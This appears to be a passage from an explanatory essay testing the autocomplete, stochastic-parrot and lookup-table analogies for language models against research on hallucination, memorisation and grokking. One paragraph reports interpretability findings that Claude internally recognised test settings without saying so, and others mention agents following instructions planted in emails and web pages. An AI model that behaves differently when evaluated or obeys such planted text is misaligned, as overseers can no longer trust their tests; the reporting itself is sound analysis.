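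The checking matters to the autocomplete analogy because a step that sounds right but does not follow will fail, however fluent the prose around it. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean tests whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote an enormous amount, but volume alone does not explain their success. It helps only if valid steps turn up among the attempts and something distinguishes them from the invalid ones. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects how original the agents' work was, but not whether the proof is correct. Neither proof shows that language models are reliable on questions that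 no program can check.

### Where the analogy works

The autocomplete analogy is a good first explanation of why chatbots make things up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so a model that has not learned it cannot work it out from a pattern. But sentences that give birthdays nearly always contain a date, so a date is the likely continuation.

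Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and telling valid statements from false ones. For the second task they mix valid statements with an equal number of random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

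where δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies, and tends to be small after pretraining. The middle term is small for birthdays as well, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A pretrained model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also state false ones. This holds even if the training text contains no errors at all.

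Their analysis also roughly estimates how often a pretrained model will make such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate is based on an old statistical method that uses the share of things seen once to estimate the share never seen. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which, under certain assumptions, a model with accurate probabilities fabricates at about the rate at which facts are missing from its training text.

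The autocomplete analogy only partly captures this explanation. Kalai and colleagues point out that their proof does not depend on predicting one word at a time, and would apply to any system that learns to match the distribution of text. The analogy also doesn't explain why models still fabricate after post-training, which the paper explains by comparing them to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and developers who tune their models to do well on tests would have a reason to discourage such guesses.

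They also cite research showing that a model's internal activity contains signals of whether its answer is accurate. This counts against Sinha's conclusion that models have no concept of truth, at least if the conclusion means that a model's internal activity is the same for true and false answers.

The analogy also helps explain why familiar wording matters so much. In the classic demonstration, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, where the answer follows mechanically from the input. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate when the answer was probable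 text. These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The explanation may still hold to some degree wherever pretraining still affects how a model behaves.

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a similar failure with an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on the boy says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models sometimes gave that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died instead. This looks like pure autocomplete, and people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. A hasty association can explain a wrong answer without showing that the person or the model can do nothing else.

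### Capability, control and risk

The most common error about capability is to assume that the training objective limits what a model can do. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that "it's just predicting the next token" can be used to explain any output after the fact, so it hardly helps anyone predict outputs in advance. The phrase describes both GPT-2, which invented history when Piper asked it about 1880, and the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. An official who wants to know whether a system can find flaws in software or pass a medical exam must test it with the tools and instructions it will have in use.

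Lin finds traces of the autocomplete analogy in an Association for Psychological Science policy, which warns authors that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". He thinks this wording treats the two kinds of plausibility as opposed and draws attention away from systems that look up sources and check their work. The warning is true and authors need it, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that no system built on a language model could get the science right.

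The autocomplete analogy also suggests that people have more control over a model's output than they do. Someone typing on a phone sees each suggestion and decides whether to accept it. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent one another 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, more than eight a second, which no person could have approved one by one. The analogy also suggests that cleaner training text would put an end to false answers, which could lead a regulator to require it. Kalai and colleagues proved that it would not do so for pretrained models, and they propose changing how tests score uncertainty.

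Relevant processing can happen inside a model without showing in its text, so it is also a mistake to assume that people can supervise a model just by reading what it writes. The rhyme studies are already evidence of this. Anthropic's method for describing internal activity found signs that Claude was treating a task as a test in 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a separate test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such signs appeared 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned the possibility in its written output. The descriptions can be wrong, so the percentages are uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, a safety test that relies only on written output may miss that the model is behaving differently because it is being tested.

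The autocomplete analogy draws attention to the risk of bad text and away from the risk of harmful actions. A wrong word in a message is embarrassing, but an agent with access to a company's servers can delete files or break into other systems before anyone reads its output. The analogy explains fabricated answers well but understates their danger. People typing on a phone notice a wrong suggestion because they know what they meant to write, whereas people who ask a chatbot for a date, a dose or a legal precedent usually don't know the answer, and a false one looks much like a true one.

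## The stochastic parrot: the claim that models handle form without meaning

The autocomplete analogy describes how a language model produces text but leaves open whether the model understands any of it. People who call a model a stochastic parrot say that it does not. "Stochastic" means involving chance, and a parrot can say "good morning" without meaning it as a greeting. On this view, a model works only with the form of language, its observable letters and sounds, and has no access to what they mean.

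### The paper behind the phrase

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models were becoming too big. Gebru and Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google, and Gebru's departure in a dispute over the paper made it famous before it was published.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The paper also denies that the resulting text rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

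In a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the definition, Salvaggio (2026) answers the objection that the web is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners by arguing that the training text contains their words but not their intentions. He is less comfortable with the definition's denial that models account for the reader's state of mind, because companies use people's ratings of answers in post-training to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

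The definition is one step in a longer argument about scale. Bender and colleagues first cite an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They then argue that a larger dataset is not necessarily more varied. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training pages from links on Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's US users were men in 2016. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large dataset dropped every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual, which must also have removed pages from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. A dataset can also grow too large for anyone to document, so nobody can trace a harmful association to its source.

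"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot metaphor while explaining how generated text does harm. People read fluent writing as the words of somebody who means it and will answer for it, even when no such person exists. The paper cites a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned the Arabic for "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them" in Hebrew. The Hebrew was fluent, so nothing in it suggested a mistake. In an interview with Tech Brew (2021), Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, described the metaphor as a warning to readers, who easily come to believe that a computer is saying something when it has only reproduced patterns.

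### The octopus on the cable

The theoretical support comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They treat meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to get across. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. Pretraining text contains expressions but not intents, so they conclude that a system trained on form alone cannot learn to connect the two, however much text it processes.

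They illustrate this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at detecting patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

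The octopus handles small talk well because it can base its answers on B's old replies. Later A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to build one and suggest improvements. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send about earlier inventions. A finds the reply sensible, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear comes after A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Nothing B wrote is useful here, so the octopus cannot help.

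Bender and Koller use the story to argue that the octopus lacks the link between the word "coconut" and coconuts, and would lack it even if all its replies were perfect. They also predict that the missing link will show when a new practical problem comes up. Current chatbots can give A workable advice about the sticks, so the prediction has held up poorly. Defenders can reply that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a model's training text includes a great deal of advice about bears. That is true, but defenders who say so concede that enough form can substitute for experience on tasks where Bender and Koller expected failure.

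Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training data held more than form, such as photographs paired with descriptions or programs paired with tests of what they do. Their argument as they stated it therefore does not cover the many current models that train on images as well as text, or models trained by reinforcement learning on checked results, such as whether a program they wrote worked.

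### How two of the authors read the phrase now

The phrase was soon applied to much more than language models. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, includes a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* headline that calls it "A Name for AI That Sounds a Bit Less Intelligent". In her March 2026 essay *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell says that the phrase refers to language models, not AI at large. A program that predicts protein shapes is not a stochastic parrot in the paper's sense. Neither is a whole chatbot product, which includes a search engine and other software, though the language model inside it might be.

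In May 2026, Bender's *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* discussed the word "just", which people often put before "a stochastic parrot" but which is not in the 2021 definition. The phrase describes how a model produces text, and "just" adds the claim that nothing else about the system matters. But Bender has used similar wording herself. Her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna describes language models as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", as quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay by a critic of the slogan.

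### Copying, surface statistics and grounding

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may mean that it copies, that it uses only surface statistics, or that its words have no connection to the world. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

The word "parrot" most naturally suggests copying, but Bender and colleagues did not claim that models only copy. Their definition involves stitching sequences together, which yields new combinations, so an original sentence is not evidence against it. Models do memorise some of their training text, and Bender and colleagues cite a study that extracted personal information from language models, more easily from larger ones. But copying cannot explain output that nobody had written before, such as the 2026 proofs in mathematics.

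The claim about surface statistics is that a model relies on regularities such as which words tend to occur near each other. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* likens this to a Markov chain, which picks each word according to how often it has followed the words just before it. The essay argues that the 2021 definition describes such a chain and that Bender and colleagues had not seen how different newer models were. Bender and colleagues did discuss the difference, writing that older models usually looked back five words or fewer, while newer ones could stay seemingly coherent over paragraphs. But they held that both kinds only predicted strings.

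In 2021 there was good evidence for the claim that models handle form without meaning. When researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding, early models did much worse. Evidence from inside later models counts against the claim. For example, the intermediate step through Texas that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku would have no counterpart in a table of which words follow which.

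Evidence does less to settle the claim about grounding, as philosophers call the connection between words and what they refer to. Suppose a chatbot checks a live timetable before it answers whether a train has left. Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. But the answer now depends on where the train is, and the octopus could not have given such an answer. People also use words for things they cannot identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could. Whether a language model belongs to that community in the relevant sense depends on what reference requires, which no test score will settle. If meaning also requires an intention to communicate, as Bender holds, even a model that had a camera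 and always answered correctly might lack that intention.

### A test with invented languages

Ordinary text is a poor test of the claim that models use only surface statistics, because the most common wording usually also fits the meaning. In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tried to separate the two in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages to models in plain English, without any sample text in those languages. The rules required output that would be very unlikely in natural text, so a model that followed familiar word patterns would break them.

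They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3, counting Qwen3 as two models because they ran it with and without step-by-step "thinking". Each of the five produced 50 outputs per rule. To check that the rules were new to the models, the researchers searched eight large training datasets for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

One group of tests used letter pairs that are rare in English. The researchers asked for an ordinary story, then for an ordinary story with the rare pairs listed in the prompt, and then for a story in a new language built from those pairs. A model that merely echoes its prompt should use the pairs about equally often in the second and third cases, because both prompts list them.

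| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story requested | Pairs form the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

*Rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs in the median story, after Zimmerman and colleagues removed text outside the stories.*

The small rise in the middle column shows that listing the pairs had some effect by itself, but a tiny one compared with instructing the models to use them. The exception was Llama-3, which had been pretrained but not later trained to follow instructions. Its use of the pairs did not differ reliably between the two cases.

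In another test, researchers told models to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the researchers specified that the extra verb must be unrelated in meaning, all five models chose less similar verbs, although neighbouring verbs in English are usually related.

The translation tests were harder. In one, a model had to translate between two invented languages that used the same three endings for different tenses. The ending "-qw" marked the past in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copied it across would get the tense wrong. About 15 such rules applied at once. All the models' outputs were closer to the correct answer than random strings were, but this is a weak test, since an output that only repeated parts of the prompt might pass it too.

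Another translation test addresses that problem because its correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. For example, "two" in the prompt must become "2" in the answer. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median output scored 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and zero for OLMo-2 and Llama-3. Across the translation tests, Qwen3 with thinking occasionally matched the answer key exactly. Familiar word patterns are a very poor explanation for an exact match when so many rules interact.

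Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics cannot explain everything these models do. They present this as an existence proof, which needs only a few clear successes, and say explicitly that it is not evidence of human-like understanding or reasoning. They measured only outputs, so they cannot say how a model represented the rules. The steep drop on the last test suggests that the models still relied heavily on familiar symbols, much as GPT-4 decoded ciphers better when the answer was a probable sentence. All the models tested are also well behind the current best.

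A more basic reason the study does not refute the octopus argument is that the rules, sentences and answers are all text. An octopus that had learned enough English could in principle pass all these tests without connecting "mother" or "cat" to anything outside the cable.

### The critics' reply and the defence

Critics of the slogan do best to ask which claim its user is making. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven. It treats the Markov chain version as refuted, and the version that attributes apparent reasoning to brittle pattern-matching as weakened or close to refuted. No experiment could settle two others, which hold that a real reasoner must be answerable to other people for what it asserts and that thought needs some ingredient no computer could have. The paper uses Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for a group united by a phrase that its members understand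 differently. Someone whose claim about copying has failed can switch to the claim about accountability, then cite the slogan again as a reason to expect poor performance.

Kelsey Piper adds in The Argument that the term described models trained only to predict text, when developers had barely begun to train them further for particular tasks. This is a good reason not to judge the performance of current products by a 2021 assessment. It does not affect the point about accountability, because further training does not make a model answerable for what it produces.

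Some critics reply that people are parrots too, because they also repeat what they hear. Bender told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people reuse phrases because the phrases mean something to them, and that they do so to communicate. She is right that repetition alone does not make people and models alike. But her answer is about intention, and it gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task.

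Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, defend the phrase but fault people who use it only to counter hype, as well as people who drop their criticism whenever models improve. In their view, the issue is in what sense models work and who is harmed. A precise use of "stochastic parrot" would specify what people lose when they hand over mental work, and which people lose it. Better models cannot refute the phrase in this sense, but nobody can use it to predict what the next model will be unable to do either.

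### Mistaken conclusions from the parrot

Bender has made such capability claims herself. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking it to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers at random. Taken literally, this is wrong. Guessing would earn about 25% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, and Zimmerman and colleagues give GPT-4's score as 86.4%. They doubt that such tests measure what they are supposed to, and a model may remember some of the answers, but remembering an answer is not chance either. If Bender meant that pretraining does not reward truth as such, she was right.

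Because a parrot repeats what it hears, the analogy suggests that whoever chooses the training text decides what the model will say. Bender and colleagues did recommend smaller, carefully documented datasets, but they also warned that audits cannot find every bias in a finished model, partly because automated measures of toxicity are unreliable and partly because auditors must know in advance which social groups to check. Clean training text also offers little protection against rules a model encounters after training. If a model can apply rules it first encounters in a prompt, as in the invented-language study, then an agent can also apply rules it finds in an email or on a web page, which a stranger may have written.

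The worst mistake about risk is to conclude that a model is not dangerous because it understands nothing. Bender and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that generated text is dangerous partly because readers will find meaning in it that nobody put there. Extremists, for instance, could fill a message board with generated posts so that a new recruit felt surrounded by like-minded people. The paper ends by warning that applications built to mimic humans believably bring a risk of extreme harms.

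Bender and Gebru have continued to warn about the risks of AI. In slides from a talk, Bender (2025) summarises the stochastic parrots paper as a list of risks, from environmental harm to text that misleads people. In an interview with Gulan (2026), she urged regulators to protect privacy, the environment, workers' right to organise and the supply of reliable information. Gebru discussed the environmental harm caused by data centres on a podcast with the journalist Gil Duran in November 2026. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) introduces the episode by asking whether talk of superintelligence is a marketing scheme.

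Most of the harms in the 2021 paper occur because somebody reads generated text or an institution uses a model to classify people. An agent can do damage without anyone reading its output, whether or not it understands the commands it issues. Mitchell has gone further than the 2021 paper did. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2025 paper she wrote with colleagues advises against autonomous agents on safety grounds and treats their abilities as far beyond parroting.

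## Lookup tables and databases: how much a network stores and how much it computes

People who call a language model a lookup table or a database mean that it stores its answers and returns the one that fits the question. In the Searchlight survey, 45% of Americans chose this description. This claim is easier to test than the claim that models handle form without meaning, because researchers can measure how much information a network's weights store and compare its output with its training text.

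A lookup table is a list that pairs each input with a stored output. To find 7 × 8 in a printed multiplication table, a child goes to row 7 and column 8 and reads off 56 without multiplying. A table that stops at 12 has no answer for 13 × 8. A database holds records and comes with software that can search and combine them, and its owner can correct or delete any record. A search engine keeps an index of documents that other people wrote and points users to them. A compressed copy is a smaller file from which a program can rebuild the original, either exactly or approximately. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared ChatGPT to an approximate copy. JPEG is a common photo format that saves space by discarding detail.

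### A machine that converses from a table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that holds conversations entirely by lookup. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, then keep those in which one party's remarks always make sense. They might base those remarks on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, to give the machine a consistent character. Each time a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

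Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block was arguing against a definition, based on Alan Turing's test, that counts anything as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever people type. His machine meets the definition without being intelligent, so he concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

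Block wrote that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it. His argument therefore does not support dismissing a neural network as a lookup table without examining how it works.

A table could give the same answers as a network, but this doesn't show that the network works by looking answers up. In principle, a table could replace any program that accepts a limited range of inputs. For example, a table of every sum of two eight-digit numbers would have about 10¹⁶ entries and would give the same sums as a pocket calculator, even though the calculator computes each sum rather than looking it up.

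### More prompts than weights

Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle. In practice, no real model could work that way. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or roughly 10⁹⁴. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a very large model has perhaps 10¹² weights. Even if every weight could store a complete answer, the table would cover only one prompt in 10⁸².

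A table could leave out nearly all of those prompts because they are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, a hundred million times the number of weights, and real prompts are often much longer than 20 tokens.

A chatbot can nevertheless respond to a sentence that nobody has written before, whereas a lookup table with no matching entry would return nothing. In Three-Toed Sloth's *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi attributes this ability to smoothing, in which a model treats contexts that look different as similar to some degree and gives similar probabilities for what comes after them.

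The calculation rules out a table with an entry for every prompt, but not a table of short fragments. There are only 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so a program could store how often each pair occurs and string pairs together into new text. To show that a network does more than this, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as they did when they found the intermediate step through Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

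### How much the weights can hold

Although a network cannot be a table of answers, its weights do store some of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit by training small networks on random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so writing one down takes 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. A network that has stored part of a sequence gives its tokens higher probabilities, which makes the sequence cheaper to write down for anyone who has the network:

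bits stored = 704 − Σ (−log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to each correct token, and the sum runs over all 64. If p is always one half, the sum is 64 and the network has stored 640 bits.

Morris and colleagues trained networks on more and more sequences until the total information stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using more precise weights, with 32 bits of computer memory each instead of 16, raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

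At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 10¹¹ weights could store 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 45 gigabytes. Developers have trained recent models on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, that is about 60 terabytes of plain text, more than a thousand times what the network could hold. Chiang describes a contest for lossless compression of a gigabyte of Wikipedia, in which the record was then 115 megabytes. At that ratio, the training text would take up about 7 terabytes, which is also the size that Morris and colleagues give for 15 trillion tokens on disk. The network could hold less than 1% of this compressed text.

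The 45-gigabyte figure is rough because it is extrapolated from networks with at most 20 million weights. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.8 bits per weight in small networks that memorised random answers. If these are closer to the truth, large networks can store even less of their training text.

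The limit applies to the total, however, so a model that cannot have stored all of its training text could still have stored almost any given book. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 31 gigabytes, enough for more than 100,000 uncompressed books as long as *The Great Gatsby*.

### Which books a model has stored

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested which books were stored in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. It used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that developers had used to train several of the models. Half were a random sample, and the rest were hand-picked and included both bestsellers and obscure titles.

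They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens and calculated how likely a model was to produce the last 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least one in a thousand. This is stricter than it sounds, since a model that gave every correct token a probability of 80% would produce all 50 only about once in 70,000 attempts. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations counted as memorised.

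Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
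| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

*Share of each book in passages that a model would complete word for word with at least the given probability, according to Cooper and colleagues (2025). "Harry Potter" is the first book in the series.*

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of Books3 passages on average, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it reproduced almost the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. An author therefore cannot tell from a low average whether a model has memorised a particular book. A model's size is not a reliable guide either, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers had memorised about 4% and 6%.

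Repetition probably explains part of the pattern, since the seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that appear all over the web. Cooper and colleagues conclude that both sides in copyright lawsuits oversimplify when authors call models giant copy machines and companies say models contain only statistical correlations. Courts have begun to rule on whether this kind of storage makes a model a copy.

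Commercial models have memorised books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests designed to elicit copying, which extracted 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the experiments with copyrighted books, however, extracted 10% or less.

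A model can also reproduce a short passage without having memorised it, because the wording is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B had trained on with similar passages from after its training. The model reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of those it had not, so predictable text could account for about a quarter of the apparent copying. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

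Code gives a similar result. In one test in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), a model closely reproduced 1.6% of Python functions from its training data, but a comparison model with less exposure to them reproduced 1.2%. Across the tests, only 0.3% to 1.0% of code samples were closely reproduced by the first model but not by the comparison model.

For books, the 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as its baseline. By this more sensitive test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But even with 100,000 attempts at each passage, the model would be likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word. At the lowest probability that still counted as memorised, a model making a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to produce the passage. Training can therefore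 make a passage vastly more probable without making it likely to appear, unlike a database, which either contains a record or does not.

### The blurry copy

Chiang's analogy fits this evidence better than the lookup table does, because it allows for a partial and distorted record. It also explains why false answers are hard to spot. Chiang recalls a Xerox photocopier copying the floor plan of a house, on which three rooms were labelled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The copy labelled all three 14.13, because the machine had saved space by storing a single image for labels that looked alike. People would have distrusted a smudged copy, but the wrong numbers were legible. Chiang thinks a chatbot's fabrications arise in a similar way, when it fills in what compression has discarded with something plausible.

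He wrote that someone looking for an exact quotation would never find it, but the *Harry Potter* results show that this is wrong for text that a model has memorised thoroughly.

Chiang also noticed that compressing data can involve finding the rules behind it. Suppose a file contains a million worked sums. The best way to shrink it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could then also do sums that were never in the file. He argued that GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, had not learned these rules. It could usually add two-digit numbers but got only 10% of five-digit problems right, and apparently failed to carry the 1. This was good evidence about GPT-3, but it did not show that training can never produce a rule.

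Chiang proposed that his analogy would stop applying when models wrote text good enough to train new models. Reinforcement learning on checked answers partly meets that condition, since it trains a model on its own successful attempts. But the checking program adds information by identifying which attempts succeeded, so the model is not learning from its own text alone.

### A table and a rule in one network

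Small networks that learn arithmetic show how memorised answers can give way to a rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 is 37 because the count starts again after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

At first the network behaved like a lookup table, giving the right answer for the pairs in its training data and usually the wrong one for the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". A table of the training pairs could not have supplied those answers, because it would have no entries for them.

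Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule the network had learned. It represents each number as a rotation, much as the hour hand of a clock turns through a certain angle for each hour. It combines the rotations for the two numbers, a and b, and then scores every possible answer c by a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos[2πk(a + b − c) / 113]

The rule has one term for each of five values of k, which the network learned in training. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A wrong answer may score close to 1 on one term, but it will score lower on others. To confirm that the network relied on this rule, the researchers removed the five corresponding frequencies from its calculations, and its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

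The rule developed gradually, while the memorised answers were still in the weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes those answers as noise that interfered with the rule. Training also penalised large weights, which eventually removed the memorised answers. So for a while the same network contained both a table and a rule, and both affected its answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that these are the only two kinds of mechanism that matter for the network's error on this task.

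Song and Ye found that a network does not always memorise first. They trained networks of different sizes on a similar task, division instead of addition, and separately timed how long each size took to memorise random answers. Small networks learned to divide without first memorising the training examples, even when they had room to store them all. Larger ones memorised faster and tended to do so before learning the rule. For several clock sizes, the smallest networks that learned to divide were, by Song and Ye's estimate, slightly too small to have stored every training answer, so the rule must have taken up less space than a list of the answers.

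Morris and colleagues saw a related shift with ordinary text. Their networks stored individual passages until the networks' capacity was full. As the training text grew beyond that point, the networks stored less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had not seen. A network trained on both sums and a much-copied novel such as *Harry Potter* can lower its loss by learning how to add and also by storing the novel, since no rule generates the novel's words. Finding copied pages in its output, or a rule for sums inside it, therefore does not show how it handles the other task.

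### Products that retrieve documents

The database picture is partly right about a chatbot with web search, which finds documents and adds passages from them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. Lin cites a test in which this raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6% to 49.0% without changing the model. But the model still writes the answer, so it can misstate a document even when the search finds the right one.

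Whether information is in the weights or in a separate store also affects who can remove it. If a company deletes a page from its search index, the product can no longer retrieve that page, but anything the model learned from it in training remains in the weights. Officials who write rules on erasing personal data need to know where a product keeps that data, because a rule written only for databases could leave out the weights.

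Some people who know how models work still prefer analogies with libraries. Shalizi, in Three-Toed Sloth, describes models as "a new form of information retrieval" and likens them to card catalogues, which also lead readers to other people's work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of letters that other people wrote. In *AI as a Fuzzy Library*, written for a University of Pittsburgh website, Cecil (2026) says he thinks of each model as a fuzzy digital library to remind himself that its answers come from human authors and may be wrong.

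Both reminders are useful, and human-like language tends to hide the authors. But a catalogue card points to a real book that a reader can fetch. An answer generated from weights alone does not come from a source lookup, and any reference it gives may be made up, like the rest of the answer. Shalizi also concludes that models are not reasoning or planning systems. That does not follow from where their material comes from, and the rhyme experiments suggest that some models do plan ahead, at least over a line of verse.

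### Trusting a record that does not exist

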